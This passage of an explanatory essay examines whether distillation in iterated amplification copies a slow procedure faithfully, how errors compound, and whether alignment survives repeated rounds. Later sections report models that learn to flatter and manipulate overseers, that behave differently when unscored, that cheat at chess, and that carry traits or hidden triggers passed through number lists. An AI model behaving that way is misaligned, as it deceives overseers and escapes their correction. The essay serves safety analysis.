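| Teacher, writing its reasoning | 92% | 45% | 62% | 94% |
| Student, plain fine-tuning on solutions | 88.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% | 0% |
| Student, full masking | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 87.0% |

Plain fine-tuning produced a student that could color familiar graphs almost as well as its teacher without writing out any reasoning. The student failed on harder graphs, about half of which the teacher still solved, and on math problems its output ran on until it hit the length limit. A test on familiar graphs alone would have made the student look like a good copy. This language model, with billions of parameters, had the same weakness as the counters that lost accuracy on unusual inputs.

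Students did best when they had to absorb only part of the chain. With 70% of it masked, the student solved 80% and 89% of the two harder sets, far more than its teacher, using about half as many tokens. The accuracy gap on the first of these sets means that student and teacher had different outcomes on at least 35% of the graphs. Kalwar and colleagues reported accuracy and length, but not how often the student's answer matched the teacher's. They also trained only on problems the teacher had solved correctly. Selecting those problems requires a way to check solutions, which iterated amplification would not have for its intended tasks.

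A related method, *on-policy self-distillation*, gives the teacher a reference solution to read instead of its own reasoning. In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied it to four models that normally reason at length and found at best small, short-lived gains on competition math. In one model's test outputs, uses of "Wait" rose from about 34,000 to 83,000, while other expressions of doubt became rarer.

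To find the cause, they built another teacher that read the solution but not the question. The change that training asks of the student then splits into two parts:

log teacher − log student = (log solution-only − log student) + (log teacher − log solution-only)

They interpreted the first part as a push to memorize the solution and the second as help that would carry over to new problems. The first part was larger than the whole because the second partly cancelled it. They therefore trained the student on the second part alone, and they report that this method beat both the original models and the standard method.

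*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the student's improvement depends on the teacher seeing the correct solution. The student was Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, and the teacher was the same model with it switched on. The student averaged 19.3% on three math competitions before training. After training, it averaged 33.1% when the teacher had read the correct solution, 33.2% when the teacher had read the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when the teacher had read no solution. The improvement evidently did not come from the correct solution.

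The student had instead learned to reason at length. Across the Qwen3 models, responses became roughly three to six times as long, and up to 70% of them contained a stray end-of-reasoning marker even though reasoning was supposed to be off. When the teacher's reasoning was also switched off, the 8B student hardly improved. The training had therefore made a fast model slow, which is the opposite of what distillation is meant to do in Christiano's scheme.

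These two studies are hard to reconcile, since one finds that the solution dominates the training signal and the other that it hardly matters. Part of the explanation may be that Shen and colleagues' extra teacher differs from the student not only in having the solution but also in lacking the question. Some of what they attribute to memorizing the solution could come from the missing question. Their students, unlike those in the other study, were also already reasoning at length.

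Adhinarta and colleagues also reexamined a version for programming, in which the teacher reads a successful attempt and any error messages. The original evaluation had used the same problems for training and testing. On problems kept out of training, 200 steps of self-distillation lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct programs, raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. Like Kalwar and colleagues, they measured accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher. They also compared the directions of the training updates. On the Qwen3 math models, the updates from every version of on-policy self-distillation pointed away from the direction that would improve results on new problems.

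### A commercial version of the loop

The company Deep Cogito says it trains its models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on existing Llama and Qwen models. The company describes amplification as using more computation to reach a better answer, with techniques such as chain of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. It describes distillation as training the model to have the improved ability without the extra computation. The two steps then repeat.

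Deep Cogito's description includes no person who splits questions and combines the replies. The company presents this as an advantage because an overseer's abilities then don't limit the model's. But in Christiano's argument for safety, each round is supposed to pass on the person's judgment. If Deep Cogito's account is accurate, its models are evidence that repeated distillation can improve performance, but they provide little evidence about whether a person's standards would survive it.

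Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four more models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters. According to the company, the largest performed about as well as the latest version of DeepSeek's R1 while using reasoning chains 60% shorter, and training all the Cogito models up to then had cost less than $3.5 million. In a footnote, the company writes that distilling without the chains of thought "is not useful, as can be expected", which fits the GSM8K result of Yu and colleagues. The company trained the largest model's reasoning as well as its answers.

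Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* describes the next release, which continued this approach. The model was built on a DeepSeek base model from November 2024, with training that supervises the reasoning chains. The Decoder's *The best open weight LLM from a US company* gives the company's figures, an average of 4,894 output tokens on benchmarks against 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chains could be shorter because the model does the missing steps internally, skips them or uses a different method.

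All of these performance and cost figures come from the developer, Deep Cogito, and none of them measures fidelity. The company could easily measure output fidelity, because its first two generations of models can answer either directly or after reasoning. It could ask each model the same questions in both modes and count how often the answers match. This would show how much of the slow procedure's behavior the fast one had kept.

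## How do small errors grow from one round to the next?

A fast model that imitates a slow procedure imperfectly gives some wrong answers. If the developer distills only once, no later model learns from those answers. In iterated amplification, the next round builds its training answers from the fast model's answers, so its mistakes become part of what the next model learns.

### A simple recursion

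Let eₙ be the share of questions that Xₙ gets wrong. Suppose the slow procedure needs k subanswers from Xₙ, and any wrong one spoils the final answer. If eₙ is small, the slow procedure is wrong about k·eₙ of the time. Suppose also that each distillation adds new errors on a share d of the questions. Then

eₙ₊₁ ≈ k·eₙ + d

and, starting from no errors,

eₙ = d(kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1).

Permutation powering is a convenient example. H splits each question into k = 2 parts, and can answer squares and cubes with lookups alone, which are always correct. If d is 0.5%, the errors grow like this:

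| Round | Exponents | Largest number of questions in the tree | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4–7 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8–15 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 16–31 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32–63 | 31 | 15.5% |

Each question in the tree is another chance for a distillation error, so the last column approximates the total error as 0.5% times the number of questions. If the errors are independent, the error after five rounds is 14.4%, close to the 15.5% in the table. After ten rounds the tree would have 1,023 questions, and the approximation would fail because it would give an error above 100%. With independent errors, the chance of a right answer would then be 0.995¹⁰²³, or about 0.6%.

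On a test with equal numbers of questions from all five bands, the model's average error would be only 5.7%. A developer who looked at that average could easily miss how unreliable the model had become on the deepest questions.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves a general version of this for a chain in which every step must be right. The chain's failure rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates and at least the error rate of its worst step, a minimum it reaches when the errors coincide. If X's two subanswers were always wrong together, the factor of 2 would disappear, and five rounds would give an error of only 2.5%.

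### What the recursion leaves out

Some errors cancel out or are too small to matter. In wildcard search, H adds two subanswers, so one that is too high by 1 and another that is too low by 1 still give the right total. A planner may pick the right transit design even if the cost estimate is off by a few percent. But in permutation powering, a wrong halfway point leads to a wrong answer unless X makes a second mistake that undoes the first, because a permutation never sends two elements to the same place.

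H can also catch errors. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for the first point on the route and then checks that a link to it exists. This catches a point that isn't a neighbor, but it misses a neighbor that leads the wrong way.

According to Aksu, if such a check accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 22.5% of wrong ones has a ratio of 4. If H asks again after every rejection, this check cuts a small error rate to about a quarter. With two subquestions, the recursion becomes eₙ₊₁ ≈ (2/4)eₙ + d, which settles at 1% instead of growing. In general, the ratio has to be larger than k to keep the error from growing. The formula assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of X's, and asking again helps only if X might give a different answer.

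The recursion also assumes that each round finishes before the next begins, whereas in 2018 a single model trained on all depths at once. If X was wrong about σ⁶, it kept training on answers for σ⁶ that H′ had built from X's answers for σ³, and these improved as X got better at σ³. Distillation can also filter out random errors, so systematic errors are the most likely to pass from round to round.

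Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on permutation powering separately for each band of exponents. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from, which corresponds to d. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on one band than X was on the band below, because it needed several correct answers from X at once, which corresponds to the factor k. The method still reached accuracy similar to that of supervised learning, so the errors did not grow out of control over five levels.

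Two details of the setup may have helped. First, the researchers made the problems larger only when X could predict at least 85% of its training answers, so X was usually fairly reliable before it faced larger ones. But this threshold measured agreement with the training answers, so an error that X had copied from the amplified system would have counted as a success. Second, the amplified system used a running average of X's parameters over about 1,000 training batches instead of the latest version, which seemed to make training more stable in early experiments.

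### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy he called *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies of an unreliable model into a system that fails much less often than any one copy. In his simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If only one copy is faulty, the other two can outvote it.

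For questions with a single right answer, a majority vote is enough. If each copy is wrong independently with probability e, at least two of the three are wrong with probability of about 3e². When H puts both subquestions to three copies, the recursion becomes

eₙ₊₁ ≈ 6eₙ² + d.

With d = 0.5%, the error settles near 0.52%, however many rounds follow. Almost all of that is new error from the latest distillation. Voting requires three times as many calls to X. If the error rises above about 20%, splitting the question adds errors faster than voting removes them, and the error grows again.

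Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated how far voting can go. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They gave every move to a separate call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, m. If the right answer has probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

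pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ).

With p = 99%, a lead of four votes would give about a 99% chance of getting every move right. Without voting, a model that reliable would fail after about 100 moves on average. Meyerson and colleagues discarded responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, because these often accompanied other mistakes.

The system completed the puzzle without error. But it relied on steps so small that the right answer was likely, and at least as likely as any wrong one. It also involved no distillation, so no model could learn any remaining errors.

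Christiano recognized that his own setting is harder because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and every copy picks one at random. If the copies cannot recognize one another's good answers, voting cannot bring the error below 1%. In a task with many steps, three copies may each start well on a different plan. Choosing one copy's first step then makes the whole system depend on that copy, unless the others can continue its plan.

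Discussion and voting also use time that the copies could have spent on the problem, so the system becomes more reliable but less capable. Christiano hoped the gains would outweigh the losses. Splitting questions multiplies a small error by a constant, while ideal voting squares it. If the error starts small enough, a developer can therefore alternate the two and improve both capability and reliability.

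### Errors that the copies share

The figure of 0.52% assumes that the copies err independently. Three copies of the same network, each giving its most likely answer, will always agree, and voting among them achieves nothing. Let c be the share of X's errors that all the copies make together. Voting removes most of the other errors but none of these, so with two subquestions

eₙ₊₁ ≈ 2c·eₙ + d.

If c is below one half, the error settles at about d/(1 − 2c). With d = 0.5% and c = 0.25, that is 1%. With the same d and c = 0.4, the formula gives 2.5%, but at that error rate the independent errors that survive voting also matter, and including them gives about 3.9%. If c is one half or more, the error grows every round. For a procedure with five subquestions, c must be below one fifth for the error to settle.

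Sampling makes copies of one model differ, but often not by much. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used language models to stand in for individual voters, reports that Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one made no measurable difference to the error for the worst-represented group.

The share of common errors may also rise as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times, once as its most likely answer and 15 times in random samples. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so a better model has a lower e but probably a higher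 c.

Copies of a model can share errors even if their samples are independent. A model that is wrong 10% of the time might have a 10% chance of error on every question, or it might always fail on the same tenth of the questions. Voting among copies helps only in the first case. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that five open models resembled the second case. On each question, a model tended to favor a particular wrong answer, and this preference explained almost all of the agreement among its wrong samples. For GPT-4.1, it explained 81–93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition math, though those data came from a different sampling setup.

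When a model reasons before answering, two wrong answers to the same problem are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found this for both Qwen3 models tested, on all five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of math problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% with reasoning off to 49% with it on. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so it did not make voting less useful overall.

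Althoubi's results also roughly indicate how many errors survive a vote. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors found in single answers, whether or not the models reasoned. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% for models that reasoned and 9% for those that did not. If three quarters of the errors survive, splitting each question into two subquestions still multiplies the error by 1.5 each round, so voting only slows its growth.

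Decomposition is supposed to produce easy problems, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi result, but these benchmarks contain hard ones. On hard problems, voting can lower accuracy, because collecting more samples makes the most likely answer more certain to win even if it is wrong. According to Althoubi's account of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered accuracy on 57% of difficult science problems for one small model and 66% for another. But in the original experiments with the method, cited in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points.

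A developer could put subquestions to different models instead of copies of one. Tan and colleagues found some support for this, since a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models' errors were correlated. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them on different architectures.

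Both findings can be true. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. Tan and colleagues counted every question the Qwen model consistently got wrong, including those the Llama model got right. The second measure is closer to c, so mixing models probably helps, though one pair of models is not much evidence.

Taking a majority vote doesn't always help enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

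Shared errors weaken checks as well. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, counting an answer as right if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. If H uses a related model to check subanswers, the check is weakest on the same errors that voting fails to remove.

### The hidden-error objection

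In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Luca Rade's entry granted that reliability amplification works as intended and would remove any error that a well-meaning copy could recognize. But Rade argued that a small error no copy recognizes would pass through the vote and into the next model. The next slow procedure would call on many copies of that model, all with the same flaw, which would affect the answers in many different ways.

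Rade expected such errors because a model learns from behavior alone and can only approximate the idea behind it. Each round of voting would keep the system close to the previous model, which had already moved slightly away from the original. Rade compared the result to a random walk of very small steps, with nothing to pull it back to its starting point. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do alignment research. These systems' mistakes would be correlated because they share weights and training data, and alignment research lacks the safe feedback that exposes undetected mistakes in other fields.

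Nobody in the thread answered Rade directly, but Christiano replied to a commenter with a related worry. The commenter noted that if level i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of getting through every level is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). With unlimited levels, that product stays above zero only if the failure rates shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Rates of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on add up to 1%, but a constant 0.5% would eventually guarantee a failure.

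Christiano accepted the basic point but thought only a special kind of failure had to be this rare. He thought a model could guess wrongly about what a person wants, as long as it treated the guess as provisional and did nothing irreversible based on it. He was optimistic that a smarter system could recognize the dangerous failures and that a model could learn to avoid them, but said this might be "the diciest part of the scheme".

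This reply does not solve Rade's problem for ordinary accuracy. Voting cannot remove a hidden error, which all the copies share and H fails to notice, so the factor k applies in full. But the objection is too strong if it means that every such error must grow. Some do not affect the final answer, and others disappear when the model trains on the same subquestion again with a better answer from the level below. An error is most likely to last if it comes from the bottom of the process or from H′, because every deeper answer then depends on it and the process has no more reliable level that could correct it.

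### Questions the copy never trained on

So far, d has been a fixed number, but a developer measures it on the training questions, and the next slow procedure may ask different ones. If X wrongly reports that a transit design includes a ferry, the planner may next ask about the cost of maintaining ferries. No correct run would have contained that question, and X may never have trained on anything like it, in which case it is more likely to make another mistake.

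The 2018 experiments provide little evidence about this danger. In permutation powering, a wrong halfway point leads to a question about another element, and such questions are common in training.

Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying an expert's actions, has studied the problem in detail. Suppose a task takes T steps, each wrong step costs 1, and the copy errs with probability ε in situations that the expert would get into. In the worst case, the copy's first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, and the expected total is at most

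εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.5%, this is about 1 wrong step in a 20-step task and about 4 in a 40-step task. If the copy recovered at once, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the worst-case bound as εT² and describes a remedy called DAgger. The copy acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the copy reaches, and the copy trains on these examples along with the old ones. With DAgger, the total grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited number of additional wrong steps.

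The 2018 setup already did something similar for H′, which kept learning from H's responses to the current X's mistakes, but X's own training questions came from a fixed mix. A developer could apply the remedy to X by adding the subquestions that H′ actually generates to X's training questions, and repeating this whenever those subquestions change.

More recent theory suggests that plain imitation is better than the quadratic bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied models that learn from n complete recordings of an expert, using the same kind of logarithmic loss as distillation. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a task is at most roughly

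log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of rules the learner is choosing among. If the copy applies one rule at every step, this bound does not grow with T. One departure can cost at most the whole value of the task, so the expected loss grows in proportion to T if every step is worth a fixed amount, and need not grow at all if the total is fixed.

The older bound still holds. It limits how bad the consequences can be for a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues ask how many recordings it takes to make errors rare across a whole task. Their guarantee requires that one of the available rules matches the expert exactly and that the copy faces tasks from the same source as the recordings. Iterated amplification can violate both conditions, because a fast copy may be too shallow to match its target and each round can bring a new mix of questions.

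Christiano agreed in the 2018 thread that the questions shift, and that the method needs a guarantee for questions that nobody can sample yet. He proposed that H keep splitting an unfamiliar question until the pieces are familiar. X would then get only questions like those it was trained on, provided that H′ can also split unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Repeated training on model output

Experiments that train models on other models' output give some idea of what many rounds might do. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text. Rare material tends to disappear first, and later models can produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance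 to the original data.

Rare kinds of answers can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are of some unusual kind, and the next model trains on 100 of its answers. The probability that none of them is of that kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of that kind to learn from and can't pass any on. In iterated amplification, a filter that discards questions with inconsistent answers could also remove hard questions from the training data, round after round.

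Keeping original data makes a large difference. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed 10% of the original text into every round, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data each round with adding new data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, they proved that the error keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error can never exceed

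1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its value after the first round. The terms shrink because each new batch of errors makes up a smaller share of the growing data set. Their experiments with language models and with models that generate images and molecules showed the same contrast.

The remedy is hard to apply to iterated amplification. In those experiments, the original data were real examples of what the researchers wanted the model to produce. Iterated amplification has no such examples for its hard questions, and keeping all of its early training answers would preserve old mistakes. Only the bottom level has reliable data, from the questions that H can answer unaided. To get the same protection at higher levels, a developer would need some reliable answers at every depth. People could produce these by running the full slow procedure on a small sample of questions, without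 using the fast copy for any subanswers.

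## When is an unfaithful copy unsafe rather than merely less accurate?

An error rate counts every wrong answer the same, but for safety it matters what the wrong answers have in common. Suppose two fast copies of the transit planner each have an output fidelity of 98%, meaning that each gives a different verdict from the planner on 2% of questions. One makes scattered mistakes, such as misreading a ridership figure or a cost. The other differs only when a particular tunnelling firm stands to gain, and then it recommends that firm's design.

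Slips are also easier to catch. If a reviewer spots nine out of ten ordinary slips, only 0.2% of the first copy's answers are undetected errors. If the second copy's departures are all of a kind the reviewer misses, the full 2% go undetected.

Christiano argued about this difference in 2018 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote his objections, and Christiano inserted replies between the paragraphs.

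### Three ways to be inexact

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky accepts what he sees as the method's central idea, that an exact imitation of a person has all of that person's good qualities, including trustworthiness. A model trained by reinforcement learning to win the person's approval is not guaranteed to be trustworthy, because it may find ways to win approval that the person would object to.

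Yudkowsky calls the problem that exact imitation avoids "X-and-only-X". Suppose a developer wants a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. The developer can test programs on scrambled cubes and count their moves, and so can train an AI to write them by rewarding good results. But a program that also varied its use of the computer's memory in a way that sent out mobile phone signals would pass every test, because the tests only measure how well it solves cubes. The developer wanted a program made to solve cubes and do nothing else, and no simple score measures the second part. Unlike a careless team, a careful one has to solve this problem before it starts training. He thought that difficulties of this sort could easily add two years to a safe project.

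A programmer with no interest in secret phone signals won't add any, and neither will an exact imitation of that programmer. Yudkowsky thinks how quickly this protection fades depends on how the imitation is inexact.

Even if the copy's outputs are numerically close to the planner's, that protects very little against errors that a person or a process has selected to do damage. The distillation loss is one measure of this closeness. If the planner always gives a certain answer and the copy gives it with probability 0.999, the loss on that question is −log 0.999, or about 0.001, whether the remaining one answer in a thousand is a random slip or the most damaging answer available.

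Alternatively, the copy might be the same person but slightly less intelligent, as in Yudkowsky's example of Christiano with five fewer IQ points. If a developer knew for certain that this was the only difference, he would trust the copy fairly well, since a slightly less intelligent Christiano wouldn't hide phone signals in a cube solver either.

Or people might be unable to tell the copy from the person. That wouldn't protect against anything people can't detect, including the phone signals and what Yudkowsky calls "an enormous amount of lethal territory".

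Ordinary distillation aims only to make the fast model's outputs close to the slow system's on questions like those in training. To argue that the copy is safe because it is merely less capable, a developer would need some reason to believe that training reduces capability without changing the model in other ways.

### Why not insist on exact imitation?

Yudkowsky argues that exact imitation takes more ability than doing the same job better. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Similarly, a program can beat Shūsaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Go player, just by finding stronger moves, but to play games that a scholar couldn't tell from his, it also has to predict which strong moves he would have missed.

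A model that could imitate a person exactly would probably be more capable than the person, and capable enough to hide something from anyone checking its work. Developers should trust it to imitate faithfully only if it is already aligned, and if they knew how to align it, they could skip the imitation. A weaker imitator is less dangerous, but its copies may no longer be intelligent, or no longer known to be good. Amplification also makes imitation harder, because the next model has to imitate a whole team of copies.

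Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows in its copies of a person. D-imperfect copies must keep the person's good character, and so must D-imperfect copies of teams of D-imperfect copies. The copies must also be capable enough, as a team, to do something that matters. He could not see a value of D loose enough for a safe model to achieve and tight enough to meet these requirements.

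### Christiano's standard

Christiano agreed with much of this, including the claim that imitating someone is harder than surpassing them. He didn't think exact imitation was plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He expected the copies to be less intelligent than their targets and to "mess up all over the place". But he wanted to rule out what he called problematic optimization, roughly a search somewhere inside the system for ways to bring about results that its overseers would reject.

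In his view, misalignment comes from specific pressures in the system, and an inexact copy is not automatically misaligned. His plan was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. To keep problematic optimization out of the copies, he relied on a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking, and on training that looks for the situations in which the model would behave worst. He considered both hard problems, and wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

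The third premise of the safety argument was that if the slow procedure is aligned, so is the model distilled from it. Under Christiano's standard, this can hold even if the model often departs from the slow procedure, as long as no departure serves a goal that nobody chose. A network that finds σ¹³(1) by the cycle method meets this standard, and so does one that gets a counter wrong on rare totals. The standard is an improvement because it doesn't require fidelity of either kind, which gradient descent often fails to produce.

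But the new standard is much harder to check, because nobody has defined problematic optimization precisely enough to test a network for it. Counting how often a copy's answers match its target's is easy, but it doesn't show whether the copy meets the standard. A copy that matches on 99.9% of questions may fail, and one that matches on only 60% may pass.

The standard also leaves out harm that the model doesn't aim at. If a less capable planner forgets to ask about flooding, the tunnel can flood even though the planner wasn't pursuing any end. Christiano treats this as a problem of competence, which amplification has to solve separately. That seems acceptable for a planning tool whose recommendations people review, but less so for a model that acts on its own.

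### Aligned for which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, doubted that "preserving alignment" from one round to the next was a meaningful goal at all. Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) points out that a system is normally aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Write Tₙ for the tasks that Xₙ works on and Pₙ for the actions it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably guarantee this:

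If Xₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ, then Xₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ using Pₙ.

But each round is meant to produce a model that does more. The scheme requires Xₙ₊₁ to be aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Pₙ₊₁, and this doesn't follow. A model's honest estimates of maintenance costs are little evidence that a city could safely let it negotiate the contracts.

One commenter replied that Christiano's models are meant to have a disposition, *corrigibility*, rather than a set of values that suits some tasks and not others. Corrigibility roughly means helping the user and keeping the user in control. The commenter thought it might be easier to learn than values and more tolerant of errors, but admitted that these advantages might not be real. The reply answers the objection as Armstrong framed it, because one disposition can cover both Tₙ and Tₙ₊₁. But it is still a prediction about behavior on unfamiliar tasks, where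 distilled models have done worst.

Armstrong had no real objection to distillation itself and thought that whether it works was an empirical question. His worry about manipulation applies even if distillation works perfectly. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops at the first appealing one. The next model trains on the accepted plans, so it learns to produce appealing plans quickly. Armstrong thought that a few more rounds of this would make the models extremely good at manipulating H.

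As a rough illustration of how fast this could happen, suppose that one plan in 1,000 relies on flattery, and that H accepts flattering plans three times as readily as others. If each model reproduces the mix of plans that H accepted, the odds of flattery triple every round. They start at 1 to 999 and reach 81 to 999 after four rounds, when 7.5% of plans rely on flattery. After eight rounds, 87% do. Every copy in this example is faithful. The fault lies in the slow procedure, so a copy that failed to pick up the flattery would be safer.

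### Aims that training did not intend

In the Rubik's Cube example, the unwanted extra is in the program the AI writes, but Christiano pointed out in one of his replies that it could also be in the AI itself. Training selects a model only for doing X, but the model may be pursuing some other aim, Y, that happened to produce X during training. Hubinger and colleagues examined this possibility at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) and called such a model a mesa-optimizer.

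Yudkowsky draws a comparison with evolution in an interview that a commenter quoted below the exchange. Natural selection optimized humans only for spreading copies of their genes, but they ended up with hundreds of smaller goals, none of which is to spread their genes.

Christiano thought the comparison with evolution proved that the problem exists but not that it is hard, because evolution made no effort to avoid it. Developers can train on situations where X and other likely aims call for different actions, and they can use a system nearly as capable as the trainee to guide the training. They also want something closer to docility than to a precise goal, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with methods already known.

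A distilled planner could go wrong in this way without any sign in its training record. It might learn the slow planner's judgment, or learn to predict whatever answer the training process will score well. Both produce the same answers on the training questions, but their answers can differ on a question that the model detects will not be scored. The small networks that learned counters and multiplication give no evidence either way, since such tasks offer a network little opportunity to develop an aim.

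### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

Experiments can more easily test a narrower worry, which is whether a copy can pick up something unwanted from answers that pass every check. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that it can, and called the effect *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
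2. Throw out every response that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Train a student on the rest. The student is the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student sometimes answers that it is the cat, although it has seen only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting point that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument applies to a teacher that got its trait from training. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the original model and θ₀ + Δ those of the teacher, where Δ is small. For some input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

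ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this step and Δ is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Matching the teacher on any input at all, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly along that change. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the argument fails.

In iterated amplification, the teacher and student would normally share a starting point. The 2018 experiments trained a single model, X, throughout, so an unwanted trait could simply have stayed in its parameters. Subliminal learning matters more when a developer tries to remove such traits by starting each round from a clean model and training it only on answers that have passed a check.

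Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of LoRA, a low-compute form of training that freezes the original parameters and learns a small addition to them. When they trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it named the wolf up to 50% of the time, compared with 9% before. With the same training but no system prompt, the text that normally tells the model its role, the figure was only 13%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA.

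*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect when all parameters of a much smaller model were trained, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. It also tested whether teacher and student need to share a starting point. When they were the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61 points.

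A shared start therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't required. It gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers. The study covered only preferences for animals, trees and colors, mostly in small models. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general ability.

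### From favorite animals to cheating

A hidden preference for wolves is harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on less innocent traits in the same way. They steered a Qwen model so that it nearly always tried to cheat at chess against an engine it could beat only by cheating. Three students trained on number lists from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. Each student played only 64 games, so the figures are rough, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of their games.

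In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. As with the phone signals in the cube solver, a test would miss this behavior unless it included the trigger.

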